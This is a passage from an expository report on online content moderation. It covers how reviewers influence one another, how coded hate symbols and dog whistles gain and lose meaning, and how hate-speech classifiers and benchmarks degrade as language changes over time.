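The researchers warn that the specialists may have been following earlier votes. One of the two agreed slightly more often when voting third (98.0%) than when voting second (96.2%), so some reviewers may give more weight to two earlier votes than to one. But the experiment had only two participants, who saw different items in each phase, and the second set may have been easier.

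Earlier votes can also contain useful information. The specialists often disagreed because only one recognised a harmless-looking image as part of a known illegal series. Seeing that colleague's vote could prompt the other specialist to look again, just as the Tigray experts learned about the cockroach insult from one another. Kappa rises whether a reviewer learns from an earlier vote or merely copies it.

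Showing reviewers a deliberately wrong verdict would help distinguish copying from learning. The Snapchat experiment came close to this, and the moderators resisted the errors. However, moderators may defer more to a colleague's decision than to an explanation on a screen.

People may also find it hard to tell when to trust an AI system's verdict. In Carvallo and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the model's certainty at 3.08 out of 5 when they saw its real confidence scores and 3.12 when they saw random numbers. This matters because platforms increasingly combine human and AI judgements, and Meta already uses language models for second opinions.

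Differences between reviewers can be useful if a platform records each reviewer's verdict before they see anyone else's. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a study by Aviv Barnoy in which a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its users applied different thresholds to the same comments. Barnoy suggests that the three may work best together. If the moderators had seen the AI system's verdicts first, they might have agreed with it more often without being more accurate.

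One of the organisations that Rottier and colleagues studied shows its reviewers how many others have voted on an image but not how they voted. A platform could also reveal the earlier verdict and the reasons for it after the reviewer has recorded their own. Reviewers who had overlooked a caption or did not know an insult could still correct themselves, and the platform would have a record of their first and revised answers.

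## How hateful symbols gain and lose their meaning

One of the experts in the Tigray study missed the cockroach insult. Even well-informed reviewers fall behind, because people keep giving hateful meanings to ordinary words and pictures, and some hateful symbols become harmless again.

### Why coded hate works

The term "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. In a 2018 chapter, the philosopher Jennifer Saul quotes a 1988 description of how small changes to a survey question could produce very different results because respondents "hear something in the question that researchers do not". The pollsters did not intend this effect. Over the next few decades, people came to use the term mainly for deliberate manipulation, usually by politicians, that most of the public is not supposed to notice.

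Saul divides dog whistles into overt and covert ones. Insiders consciously recognise the hidden meaning of an overt dog whistle, as fans of the pigeon meme would recognise a lone pigeon emoji. A covert dog whistle influences people without their noticing, often through racist attitudes that they consciously reject. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, notes that political scientists have long identified "inner city" and "law and order" as covert racist codes. The emojis and runes that platforms moderate are mostly overt in Saul's sense, so somebody can explain their meaning to a reviewer.

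Some evidence suggests that coded language works as intended. Albertson (2015) found that religious messages persuaded people from the speaker's own religious group whether the message was explicit or coded. Explicit messages did not persuade outsiders, but coded ones persuaded them as much as a similar speech with no religious reference. A speaker could therefore use coded language to appeal to one group without losing the other.

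Coded speech also protects the speaker. If the Danish family complains about the pigeon emoji under their photograph, the poster can say that he likes birds. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that this deniability makes manipulative political speech less risky for the speaker, helps it spread and makes it seem more acceptable. That is plausible for memes, since someone who would never share the sentence "Danes are dirty" might share a funny picture of a pigeon. But the argument is philosophical, and measuring the effect would require comparing how far coded and explicit versions of the same message spread.

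Philosophers and linguists disagree about how insiders understand the hidden message. Some think insiders work it out from what they already believe, but McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, objects that dog whistles need some kind of convention. Each view seems right for some posts. Anyone who thinks pigeons are dirty can work out the meaning of the original meme, which has a photograph and a caption. Hardly anyone could tell that a lone pigeon emoji refers to Danes without having learned the code. Such a convention helps moderators because newcomers have to learn it from posts that make the meaning clear, and moderators can learn it from the same posts.

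McCready also distinguishes dog whistles that add to what a sentence communicates from "identifying" ones, which signal what kind of person the speaker is. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy forbids attacks, but a man who puts a Kolovrat in his profile may be showing other neo-Nazis that he is one of them without attacking anyone. Meta's rules on designated symbols cover that case better.

### The career of Pepe the Frog

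The cartoonist Matt Furie created Pepe the Frog in 2005 for *Boy's Club*, a comic about four easygoing housemates. Over the next ten years, people turned Pepe into one of the internet's most popular reaction images, usually sad or smug. Far-right users of anonymous forums then began to draw him as a Nazi. In October 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, retweeted a picture of himself as Pepe. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, added the frog to its database of hate symbols in September 2016. A few weeks later, Furie and the ADL began campaigning to reclaim him. In 2019 pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong adopted Pepe as a mascot, with no apparent connection to the American far right.

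Pepe the Frog's hateful stage overlapped with the innocent stages before and after it. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) counted memes posted between July 2016 and July 2017, the period in which the ADL listed Pepe as a hate symbol. A sad version of the frog was the most common meme on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. It was the third most common on Reddit and the twelfth on Twitter, where people mostly shared harmless memes. The researchers found 525 groups of near-identical frog images. In one, a smug Pepe wore a Nazi officer's cap in front of the gates of Auschwitz. Others referred to Brexit or the terrorist group ISIS.

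The ADL allowed for this overlap in its entry, saying that most uses of Pepe were not bigoted and that people should judge each one in context. A list that recorded Pepe only as a hate symbol would have left out this most important part of the ADL's judgement. Zannettou and colleagues report that Facebook was planning a similar approach in 2018, taking steps to ban Pepe when people used him "in the context of hate".

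Once newspapers have explained that Pepe the Frog is used as a dog whistle, a racist who posts him can no longer count on outsiders to see only a cartoon. He can still deny that he meant anything by it, because so many other people post Pepe innocently. The Hong Kong protesters who reclaimed Pepe weakened his link to racism, but harmless uses of a symbol also make the hateful ones easier to deny.

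The Nazis adopted the Odal rune centuries after people had started writing with it, and it still has innocent uses. The "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature of a greedy Jewish man, was hateful from the start. It has no ordinary meaning, so people who use it disguise it by merging it with other pictures.

### Tracking images across the web

Zannettou and colleagues studied how memes travel from fringe communities to the rest of the internet. They collected 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts on Twitter, Reddit, /pol/ and Gab, a social network that attracted many far-right users. Software gave each image a fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros, designed to be similar for images that look alike. It treated two images as versions of the same picture if their fingerprints differed in at most eight places.

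The researchers then grouped the images from three fringe communities: /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a section of Reddit for Trump supporters. They identified about 12,600 of the groups by comparing them with images on Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, and searched all four platforms for matches. Three of the researchers checked the identifications of 200 groups and judged 89% correct.

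The researchers used a statistical model called a Hawkes process to estimate which community had influenced which. It assumes that each post of a meme makes further posts more likely for a while, both in the same community and elsewhere. If a frog meme appears on /pol/ and soon afterwards on Twitter, the model assigns /pol/ some of the credit for the Twitter post. It assigns less if the gap is long or if Twitter users were already posting that meme regularly.

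By this estimate, 100 meme posts on The_Donald led to about 46 posts in the other communities, while 100 on /pol/ led to about four. But /pol/ users posted about 1.6 million memes and The_Donald users about 82,000, so /pol/ still caused more posts elsewhere, roughly 69,000 compared with 38,000. Zannettou and colleagues compare /pol/ to natural selection because its users produce a huge number of memes and only a few catch on outside. Memes tagged as racist spread less well than others, with 100 of them on /pol/ leading to only about one post elsewhere.

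That last result depends on a questionable label. The researchers counted a meme as racist if its Know Your Meme entry had a tag such as "racism" or "antisemitism". The Happy Merchant had one and Pepe did not, so even an image of Pepe at the gates of Auschwitz counted as non-racist. The study could therefore have missed the racist memes that spread most easily, those that most people see as harmless. The researchers also left analysing the text posted with the images for later work, so they could not separate people who shared a caricature from people who condemned it.

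The study also does not show that most memes start in fringe communities, because the researchers tracked only images that had appeared in one. *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes* (2022) is a better guide to where memes begin. Its researchers spent a month tracking new memes across nearly all the public English-language, meme-focused communities they could find. They found that large, central communities produced the memes that spread furthest. Hateful memes may be an exception, since moderators in those communities are more likely to delete them.

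Fingerprints work well for finding copies of an image but badly for finding new drawings of the same idea. If somebody redraws the pigeon meme with a different bird on a different beach, the new image's fingerprint will look nothing like the original's. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018) calls its count of Happy Merchant memes a lower bound because people grafted the caricature onto well-known memes, and such blends are hard to identify. The count still showed a sudden rise on Gab right after the far-right rally in Charlottesville in August 2017.

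Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, used embeddings to look for these blends. An embedding is a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, where things with similar meanings are close together. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, which places both on the same map. A photograph of a pigeon therefore ends up near both a drawing of a pigeon and the word "pigeon".

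Positions on this map can also be added together. Adding the Happy Merchant's position to a particular politician's gives a new position, and the images nearest to it are likely to show the politician drawn as the caricature. Qu and colleagues used this method on images from 4chan and found about 3,300 variants, some of them linked to specific countries, people or organisations. They checked 100 by hand and found that 22 were wrong. If those 100 were typical, about 2,600 of the variants were correctly identified. An error rate of 22% is acceptable in a tool that suggests images for a moderator to check, but far too high for one that deletes images without review.

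Information about how related memes evolved can also help a model judge a meme. *Evolver* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave vision-language models this information and improved their performance on three sets of memes.

### One emoji, several meanings

Like Pepe, the monkey emoji had several meanings in the popular posts that the Oversight Board searched, from harmless jokes to racist abuse. The Board did not publish percentages, so its sample shows only roughly how common each use is.

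The Oversight Board cites a study of abuse on Twitter in 2020, in which the English footballers' union and a data company found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets to players. Of these, 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist tweets, or nearly 500, used emojis.

Meanings also differ between languages. *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language* (Cohen Montemayor, 2025) reports that the monkey emoji often appears in antisemitic posts in Arabic but rarely in English ones. The comment, written for CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, links this to a verse in the Quran that some people interpret as comparing Jews to apes. English has its own codes, such as a juice box, which is used because "juice" sounds like "Jews". An English-speaking reviewer who knows the monkey only as an insult to Black people could easily misread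 the Arabic posts.

One of CyberWell's examples closely resembles the pigeon under the Danish family's photograph. A Jewish influencer posted a family picture for the Jewish New Year, and two people replied with rat and devil emojis. The replies named nobody, but her caption and profile made the target clear. CyberWell recommends judging such comments together with the post they reply to, as Meta's guidance also requires.

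CyberWell chose its examples to show a problem and gives no figures for how often people use the same emojis innocently, so its proposals can be too broad. An earlier comment, Cohen Montemayor's (2025) *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*, discusses the inverted red triangle, which the Nazis used to mark political prisoners in concentration camps and Hamas now uses in videos to mark people it is about to attack. The comment accepts that the triangle can also express support for Palestinians or simply point at something, but it recommends that Meta remove any post about the Israel–Hamas war that contains the triangle. That rule would remove almost every post that uses the triangle to support Palestinians, as well as news reports that show the symbol to explain it, because these are also about the war.

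### Words that keep their innocent meaning

A word can also have a hateful and an innocent meaning at the same time. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) set out to list English words that were once neutral and have become derogatory, but still have their ordinary meaning. They merged nine existing lists of abusive words and filtered the result in stages.

| Filter | Entries left |
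|---|---|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep single words of at least four letters that have a usable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with a neutral and a derogatory sense that occur in both old and modern texts | 2,503 |
| Have a language model check the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two models judge the words as a linguist of the early 1900s and as a modern one | 23 |
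| Check by hand | 19 |

The old texts were American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the modern ones were online posts from 2001 to 2024, mostly from extremist forums. The final list includes "snowflake", "curry", "pansy" and "karen". A filter that deleted every post with the word "curry" would remove some insults to South Asians, but it would also remove many harmless posts, such as recipes.

The total of 19 reflects the filters more than it reflects English. The researchers ran each of the two models ten times. The words picked in any two runs of the same model overlapped by only about 20%, and those picked in single runs of different models by about 5%. The researchers kept a word only if both models had picked it at least once, so they probably discarded many good candidates.

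They also checked that five words they already knew had changed, including "snowflake", passed every stage. All five did, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the instructions for the historical linguist gave the model "snowflake" as an example of a word that was not offensive.

Several words on the list would not interest a hate speech moderator. "Scab" insults people who work during a strike and "shill" insults people who secretly promote something for money, and Meta's policy does not treat either behavior as a protected characteristic. The list is more useful for testing whether software can tell two meanings of a word apart.

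Every word on the list moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers seldom printed slurs and the modern posts came largely from extremists. They note that people also abandon or reclaim slurs, but their method was very unlikely to find an example. Researchers know much less about how words stop being hateful than about how they become hateful.

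### Whether a model can learn the code

Extremists also invent words. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and Incels, where men who call themselves involuntarily celibate share misogynistic views. Software picked out 3,050 words from each forum that its members seemed to use in a special way. An expert on each group then judged whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. This test is close to McCready's idea of an identifying dog whistle. The experts accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

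The researchers gave the same task to seven language models from 2024. The best model had an F1 of 80% on Incels and 64% on Stormfront. Incels was easier partly because its members build many words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score on Incels fell to 71%.

Recognising a code is less useful than understanding it. In one test, a model had to translate a post that used two of the forum's terms, one for suicide and one for the mass murder of women. The model translated them as references to romantic relationships and emotional distress. A moderator who relied on that translation would have missed the violence.

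The model did much better when it had examples. With only a word and a general explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. It reached only 73.5% on Stormfront's language. Stormfront's members use more acronyms and symbols, and it is hard to work out what an acronym stands for from seeing it used. The ten example posts for "apache", which can be part of a joke about transgender people, all happened to be about helicopters, so they didn't show that use.

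Newer models would probably do better, especially on codes that organisations such as the ADL have publicly explained. The result with ten posts still suggests that a platform can teach a model a new code without retraining it, but someone has to notice the code first.

### What observation cannot settle

None of these studies can establish what a particular poster meant. Two people can post the same pigeon under the same photograph, one to insult the family and the other because he saw a friend do it and thought it was about the seaside. Their other posts can make one explanation more likely, such as when one of them posts pigeons only under pictures of Danes. But in a counting study, both posts count as the same event.

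Quaranto asks whether a dog whistle has to be intentional. Critics who hear racism in "law and order" often infer that the speaker meant it, and the speaker can easily reply by denying that. If a dog whistle can be unintentional, as Saul also thinks, then the friend's pigeon is a dog whistle too, and the family has reason to be upset by either post. A platform could then remove both posts without calling both posters racists, and reserve strikes for cases where the intent is clear.

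A fall in the number of posts using a hateful emoji is also hard to interpret. People may have lost interest, switched to another code or moved to a private group, or the platform may have deleted the posts before researchers could collect them.

The hardest problem is that researchers mostly find codes by starting from something already known. Franzese and colleagues started with published lists of abusive words, and de Kock and colleagues started with two notorious forums. Zannettou and colleagues could name only the memes that had an entry in an encyclopedia, and about 51,000 of their image groups matched no entry. Many of these were screenshots and other clutter, but a hateful symbol that nobody had documented yet would have been among them.

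Researchers could at least estimate how many hateful codes they are missing. Suppose two teams search separately and each finds 50 codes, but only ten are on both lists. Each team found a fifth of the other's codes, which suggests that it found about a fifth of all codes, so the total would be around 250. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The true number would probably be higher, because the estimate assumes that every code is equally easy to find, and people design these codes to be hard to find.

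## Whether fixed labels hold up over time

A list of hateful symbols starts to go out of date as soon as people know what is on it. Some users drop a listed symbol for a new one, while others pick up the old symbol for harmless reasons.

Suppose fans of the pigeon meme make 1,000 hateful posts a month on a small platform, all with the pigeon emoji, and 250 other posts a month also contain it. The platform starts removing every post with that emoji. A year later, the fans still make 1,000 hateful posts a month, but 700 of them use a seagull emoji instead. The local football club has also adopted the pigeon as its mascot, and 2,700 harmless posts a month now contain the pigeon emoji.

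| Per month | When the tag is new | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 1,000 | 300 |
| Hateful posts missed | 0 | 700 |
| Harmless posts removed | 250 | 2,700 |
| Precision | 80% | 10% |
| Recall | 100% | 30% |

Nobody has changed the tag. If the fans had switched to seagulls but the club had chosen another mascot, precision would have fallen only to 55%, because 300 of the 550 posts with pigeons would still have been hateful. If the club had adopted the pigeon but the fans had kept using it, recall would have stayed at 100% and precision would have fallen to 27%.

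The platform could easily notice the loss of precision. If a moderator checks 100 random posts that the tag removed, about 80 will be hateful at first and about 10 a year later. That sample will never include the seagull posts, because the tag doesn't remove them. To find them, the platform has to check posts that are still up or look at what users report.

### Classifiers trained on older posts

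A classifier can take the rest of the post into account, so it should cope better than a tag. But it learned from labels that people gave at a particular time. Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Time of Your Hate* because it affected their own project, a website that mapped hate speech against immigrants in Italy every day using a classifier trained on tweets from 2017.

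They trained two models on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 fell by 0.28 for the type of classifier the website used and by 0.23 for a newer language model. The topics changed almost every month. In January 2019, for example, many tweets were about the *Sea-Watch*, a rescue ship that the Italian government would not let into port.

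Hateful tweets also became rarer over the six months, which lowers precision and F1 even if a model is no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Suppose a model catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it flags 400 hateful and 50 harmless posts, for a precision of 89%. If only 100 are hateful, it flags 80 hateful and 90 harmless posts, for a precision of 47%.

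Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* by keeping the share of abusive posts constant. They split each of five existing datasets in two ways. In one, they picked the training and test posts at random from the whole period. In the other, they trained the model on the oldest 70% of posts and tested it on the newest 15%. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts.

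| Dataset | Period | Random split | Oldest posts to newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |

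The scores barely changed over a few days or months but dropped a lot over two or three years. In the Chinese dataset, however, labels from the earlier years still worked well at the end of an eight-year period.

How the posts were collected probably explains much of this difference. Many of the later abusive English tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*, because the search for tweets included the show's hashtag. The contestants' names rarely appeared in the older tweets used for training. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", which people used throughout the period.

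Jin and colleagues also tested a model that had already learned from 11 other English datasets. It found 84% of the abusive English tweets with the random split but only 40% with the split by date. It missed abuse about new subjects, but its precision rose slightly, and the posts it flagged were still mostly abusive.

### Language models on dated posts

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested in *Hatevolution* whether models that do well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test posts, also handle changing language. They had 20 models classify 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, while its F1 on harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. Most of the other models showed a similar decline on hateful posts.

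The researchers suggest that models rely on words' older associations. "Gammon", for example, used to mean only ham but is now also a British political insult. They could be right, but the published scores support a simpler explanation for most of GPT-4o's decline.

One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, called every post harmless, so its score for each year depends only on how many posts were harmless. Those scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts and about 29% of the 2022 posts were hateful. Together with GPT-4o's own scores, these shares imply that GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. Its precision fell from about 72% to 48%, but the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose only from about 30% to 36%.

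If GPT-4o had kept the same error rates as in 2017, its F1 in 2022 would still have dropped to about 0.64 because hateful posts were rarer. That drop accounts for roughly four fifths of the actual decline. The rest could be chance, because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts.

The test is also weak evidence of how models judge posts newer than their training data. GPT-4o's training data ran until October 2023, and every post in the test was older than that. Few people would now choose any of these 20 models for moderation, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

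In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or phrase that entered English between 2020 and 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". A model that handles the new word correctly should give both sentences the same label. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 11%. Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, changed its label in only 2.9% of pairs and had the best F1 score.

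Most of these new words have nothing to do with hate, so the test measures whether unfamiliar words change a model's labels, not whether the model can detect a new hateful code. It also lacks a control that swaps in ordinary synonyms, which might change the labels just as often.

### Whether benchmarks predict performance on dated posts

The best-known claim in *Hatevolution* is that a model's rank on fixed benchmarks does not predict its rank on the two dated tests. *Hatevolution* compares model rankings on four fixed benchmarks with those on each dated test, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The eight correlations were between −0.31 and 0.19.

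With only 20 models, such estimates are very uncertain. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. The interval comparing HateCheck, one of the benchmarks, with the Reddit posts runs from −0.59 to 0.13. Even if the estimates were right, they would be weak evidence that the rankings are unrelated or reversed.

But the figures do not match the scores in the paper's tables. Ranking the 20 models by those scores gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the four benchmarks and the Reddit posts, and of 0.57 to 0.68 between the benchmarks and the sentence pairs. The mismatch is visible at the bottom of the rankings, where the same three models take three of the last four places on both HateCheck and the Reddit posts. The paper's correlations between benchmarks do not match the scores either. For HateCheck and Dynabench, another benchmark, the paper reports 0.39, but the correlation calculated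 from the scores is 0.93.

The data therefore support almost the opposite of the claim. Models that did well on the fixed benchmarks usually did well on the dated posts, partly because the smallest models did badly on everything. This doesn't make fixed benchmarks a good way to measure decay, because every model could get worse over time without changing rank.

### A similar test in Persian

The closest thing to a replication is *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), in which three native speakers labeled 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. It found the opposite trend. OpenAI's GPT-5, given no examples, had an F1 score of 0.60 on tweets from 2013 and 0.91 on tweets from 2022.

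The share of hateful tweets in the sample rose from about 18% in the earliest year to about 48% at the peak, which would raise F1. The later tweets must also have been easier to judge, because GPT-5's recall rose from 66% to 88%, and recall does not depend on how common hateful posts are. Bokaei and colleagues found that people used a wider range of words in the early years, which may have made those tweets harder to judge.

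Together, the Reddit and Persian results show that a model's score can rise or fall sharply from year to year without the model getting out of date. To measure decay, researchers need to keep the share of hateful posts constant, as Jin and colleagues did, and test models on posts written after their training data ends.

The Persian tweets also show that up-to-date labels may not be enough for models to detect coded hate. Even models trained on tweets from all ten years had an F1 of about 0.06 or less on implicit hate, compared with 0.84 on explicit hate. In one tweet the models missed, the user asked clerics which colour of rope they preferred. Readers who know the reference understand this as a call to hang the clerics, but none of the words is hateful.

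### The lack of dated tests for memes

Very little evidence of this kind exists for images. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, could not find a usable set of dated memes, so they collected 2,000 from Twitter, 500 from each quarter of 2025. Their test covers one year and harmful memes in general, not only hateful ones. No published test appears to follow hateful memes over several years or track a single emoji or symbol in labelled posts as its meaning changes.

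*AVMeme Exam* (2026) tested whether models understand well-known sounds and video clips. Models did best on memes from 1980 to 2000 and worse on those from before 1980 or after 2020. The researchers suspect that training data covers very old and very recent memes less consistently. A model that doesn't know what a new meme means will probably struggle to tell whether it is hateful, but the test did not measure that.

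A meme classifier can also fail on real posts for reasons unrelated to time. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) tested models trained on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset on memes from Pinterest, matching the two samples so that 37% of the memes in each were hateful. The best model that combined picture and text had an F1 of 0.50 on Facebook's memes and 0.38 on Pinterest's.

Part of the problem was that software on a live platform has to extract a meme's text from the picture, while Facebook's dataset supplies it. When the researchers used extracted text for Facebook's memes, F1 fell to 0.47. The Pinterest memes were also more varied. About 15% were only text and 7% were screenshots, while almost all of Facebook's were photographs with a caption. A classifier based on CLIP scored slightly higher on the Pinterest memes (0.57) than on Facebook's (0.56), perhaps because CLIP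 was trained on about 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet.

These scores are rough because Kirk and colleagues labelled the Pinterest memes by search term, counting any result for "sexist memes" as hateful and any result for "wholesome" as harmless. Still, if a platform's meme classifier does worse in use than it did on a benchmark, the platform should check whether the classifier reads captions properly before blaming new slang.

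### Labelling new posts regularly

The most obvious remedy is to keep labelling new posts and retraining the classifier on them. Florio and colleagues tested this by training models on the months just before each test month. Performance still tended to fall, but by less than with the fixed set from 2015 to 2017. They estimated that the language model needed training tweets no more than about six months older than the tweets it classified. Adding the older set made that model worse but helped the simpler classifier.

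Platforms mostly judge new posts, and the Persian results suggest they would gain little from also keeping their old labels. On tweets from 2020 to 2022, a model trained on tweets from all ten years had an average F1 of 0.85, while one trained on a separate set from 2020 to early 2023 had 0.87. The ten-year model did better overall, with an average of 0.79 against 0.75, but the other model lost most of its points on tweets from 2013 to 2015.

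Models trained on a single year did much worse, averaging between 0.64 and 0.68. But each was trained on only about 800 tweets, so the lower scores could be due to the small amount of data, its narrow time range, or both.

Neither study used images, but regular labelling is the remedy with the best evidence. It would also deal with both changes in the pigeon example if the platform labelled a random sample of all posts. If the platform labelled only the posts that its tag had removed, it would learn about the football club but not about the seagulls.

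### Dated entries with several meanings

Suppose people use a pigeon as a hateful symbol, and a football club later adopts it. The platform can't relabel the old pigeon posts as harmless, because they were hateful when people made them. But if it keeps the old labels and adds new ones without dates, a classifier will learn from posts that look alike but have opposite labels. The platform therefore needs to record when each meaning applied.

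An entry for the pigeon emoji could list the bird, the insult to Danes and the mascot. For each meaning, it could give the language and region, some example posts, the words or pictures that usually accompany it, and the date of the last check. A reviewer could read the entry in a minute, and a platform could give it to a policy-reading model along with the rules.

The evidence for this remedy is limited and comes from text. Jin and colleagues describe a 2022 study by McGillivray and colleagues, who listed words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020. A classifier that used this list detected offensive language effectively despite being trained on a smaller, older set of posts. This suggests that a short list of recent changes can replace some new labels. The study doesn't show how well entries for emojis or symbols would work, and someone still has to notice each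 new meaning.

### Looking up similar memes

A model can also judge new memes by comparing them with labelled ones, which a platform can add or replace without retraining the model. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to give similar embeddings to memes with similar content and the same label. The system finds the labelled memes closest to the new one and takes a vote of their labels, giving more weight to more similar memes. Accuracy stopped improving once the vote included about 20 memes.

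In one study, researchers trained a model on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and tested it on political memes about COVID-19. Its ordinary classifier labelled 52% of them correctly. The same model got 82% right when it looked up similar memes. A conventionally trained version with four labelled examples in its prompt got 62% right.

That is a big improvement on an unfamiliar subject, but the memes the system looked up came from the same collection as the test memes. People had already labelled many memes about COVID-19. The pigeon meme would be much harder to judge in its first month, because there would be no similar memes to find. Mei and colleagues also tested the system on different datasets rather than on later memes, which is a weaker test of whether it keeps up with change. Huang and colleagues' method, which shows a model related memes from which a new one may have evolved, has a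 similar limitation because, for simplicity, they took the related memes from the dataset's own training examples.

When Jiang and colleagues gave the look-up system labelled memes from the previous quarter instead of the current one, its F1 fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. This suggests that stored examples can become outdated within months. But even with current examples, the system was right only 45% to 55% of the time, which is no better than chance, so it may never have worked properly on these memes.

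The researchers' own method stores the idea behind a meme instead of the meme. A large model analyzes harmful memes that other models missed and lists the steps someone might have taken to design them. One such step is replacing a real weapon with a creeper, an exploding monster from Minecraft, as some fans of the game do to express threats of violence. For each new meme, the system retrieves similar steps and gives them to the model as guidance. GPT-4o correctly judged 31 of 50 memes with this kind of substitution on its own, and 47 with the guidance.

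GPT-4o's F1 was seven points higher with ideas from the previous quarter than with current ones in one quarter, and about one point lower in the other two. Each quarter had only 100 test memes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The approach is still promising because people who redraw a meme often keep the idea. If the fans replace the pigeon with a seagull, a stored note that they compare Danes to greedy birds could help a model judge the first seagull meme, but a tag for the pigeon would be useless.

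### Retraining on posts written to fool the model

Some researchers try to prepare models in advance. They have people write posts that the current version gets wrong, retrain the model on those posts, and repeat. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four versions of one model from successive rounds of this training.

| Version | HateCheck benchmark | Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | Sentence pairs with new words |
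|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Round 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Round 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Round 4 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The extra rounds greatly raised macro F1 on the benchmark but did not help on either dated test. People trying to fool a model probably write unusual sentences, and learning to handle those may not make the model any better at ordinary Reddit posts. These versions are also the main exception to the rule that models with good benchmark scores do well on dated posts. The last three versions took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth, tenth and eleventh on Reddit. A platform should therefore be suspicious of a high benchmark score if the developers trained the model on material much like the benchmark.

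### Where a fixed tag is enough

A fixed label works best for exact copies of an image that people post for only one purpose. The label stays accurate, and hash matching finds copies far faster than a reviewer could. The first decision has to be right, though, as shown by the Colombian cartoon that was wrongly added to a matching bank. Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful removal if the software ignores the surrounding text, since a newspaper may print a hateful image to report on it.

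Tags can also work for a symbol with one dominant use, such as the Happy Merchant caricature. If 950 of every 1,000 posts with a symbol are hateful, a tag has 95% precision, and harmless uses would have to increase nineteenfold before precision dropped to 50%. The platform would still need to look for whatever people use in place of the symbol.

Once a symbol has several common meanings, the platform can keep the tag but use it to select posts for review instead of removing them automatically. In the pigeon example, one in ten posts with a pigeon is hateful after a year, which is far too few to justify automatic removal. But if about 1% of all posts on the platform are hateful, a reviewer checking posts with a pigeon would still find ten times as many hateful posts as one checking the same number at random.

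## What models take over from human labels and written policies

Suppose a platform asks five people whether the pigeon meme is hateful, stores one answer, and trains a classifier on thousands of such answers. The stored answer depends on five things, and the classifier takes over all of them:

- The definition the raters used. If the rule does not protect nationality, all five should mark the meme as harmless, and the classifier will learn to ignore attacks on Danes.
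- The choice of raters. People who have never heard of the trouble at the resort may see only a joke about tourists.
- The merging of their votes. If three raters say "not hateful" and two say "hateful", the platform stores "not hateful".
- The context they did not see. An image file doesn't show that somebody posted the meme under a Danish family's account of being shouted at.
- The date. A label from April can't reflect the football club's new mascot in May.

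A meme that three of five raters found harmless gets the same label as one that all five found harmless, so the classifier can't tell from the label whether the raters disagreed.

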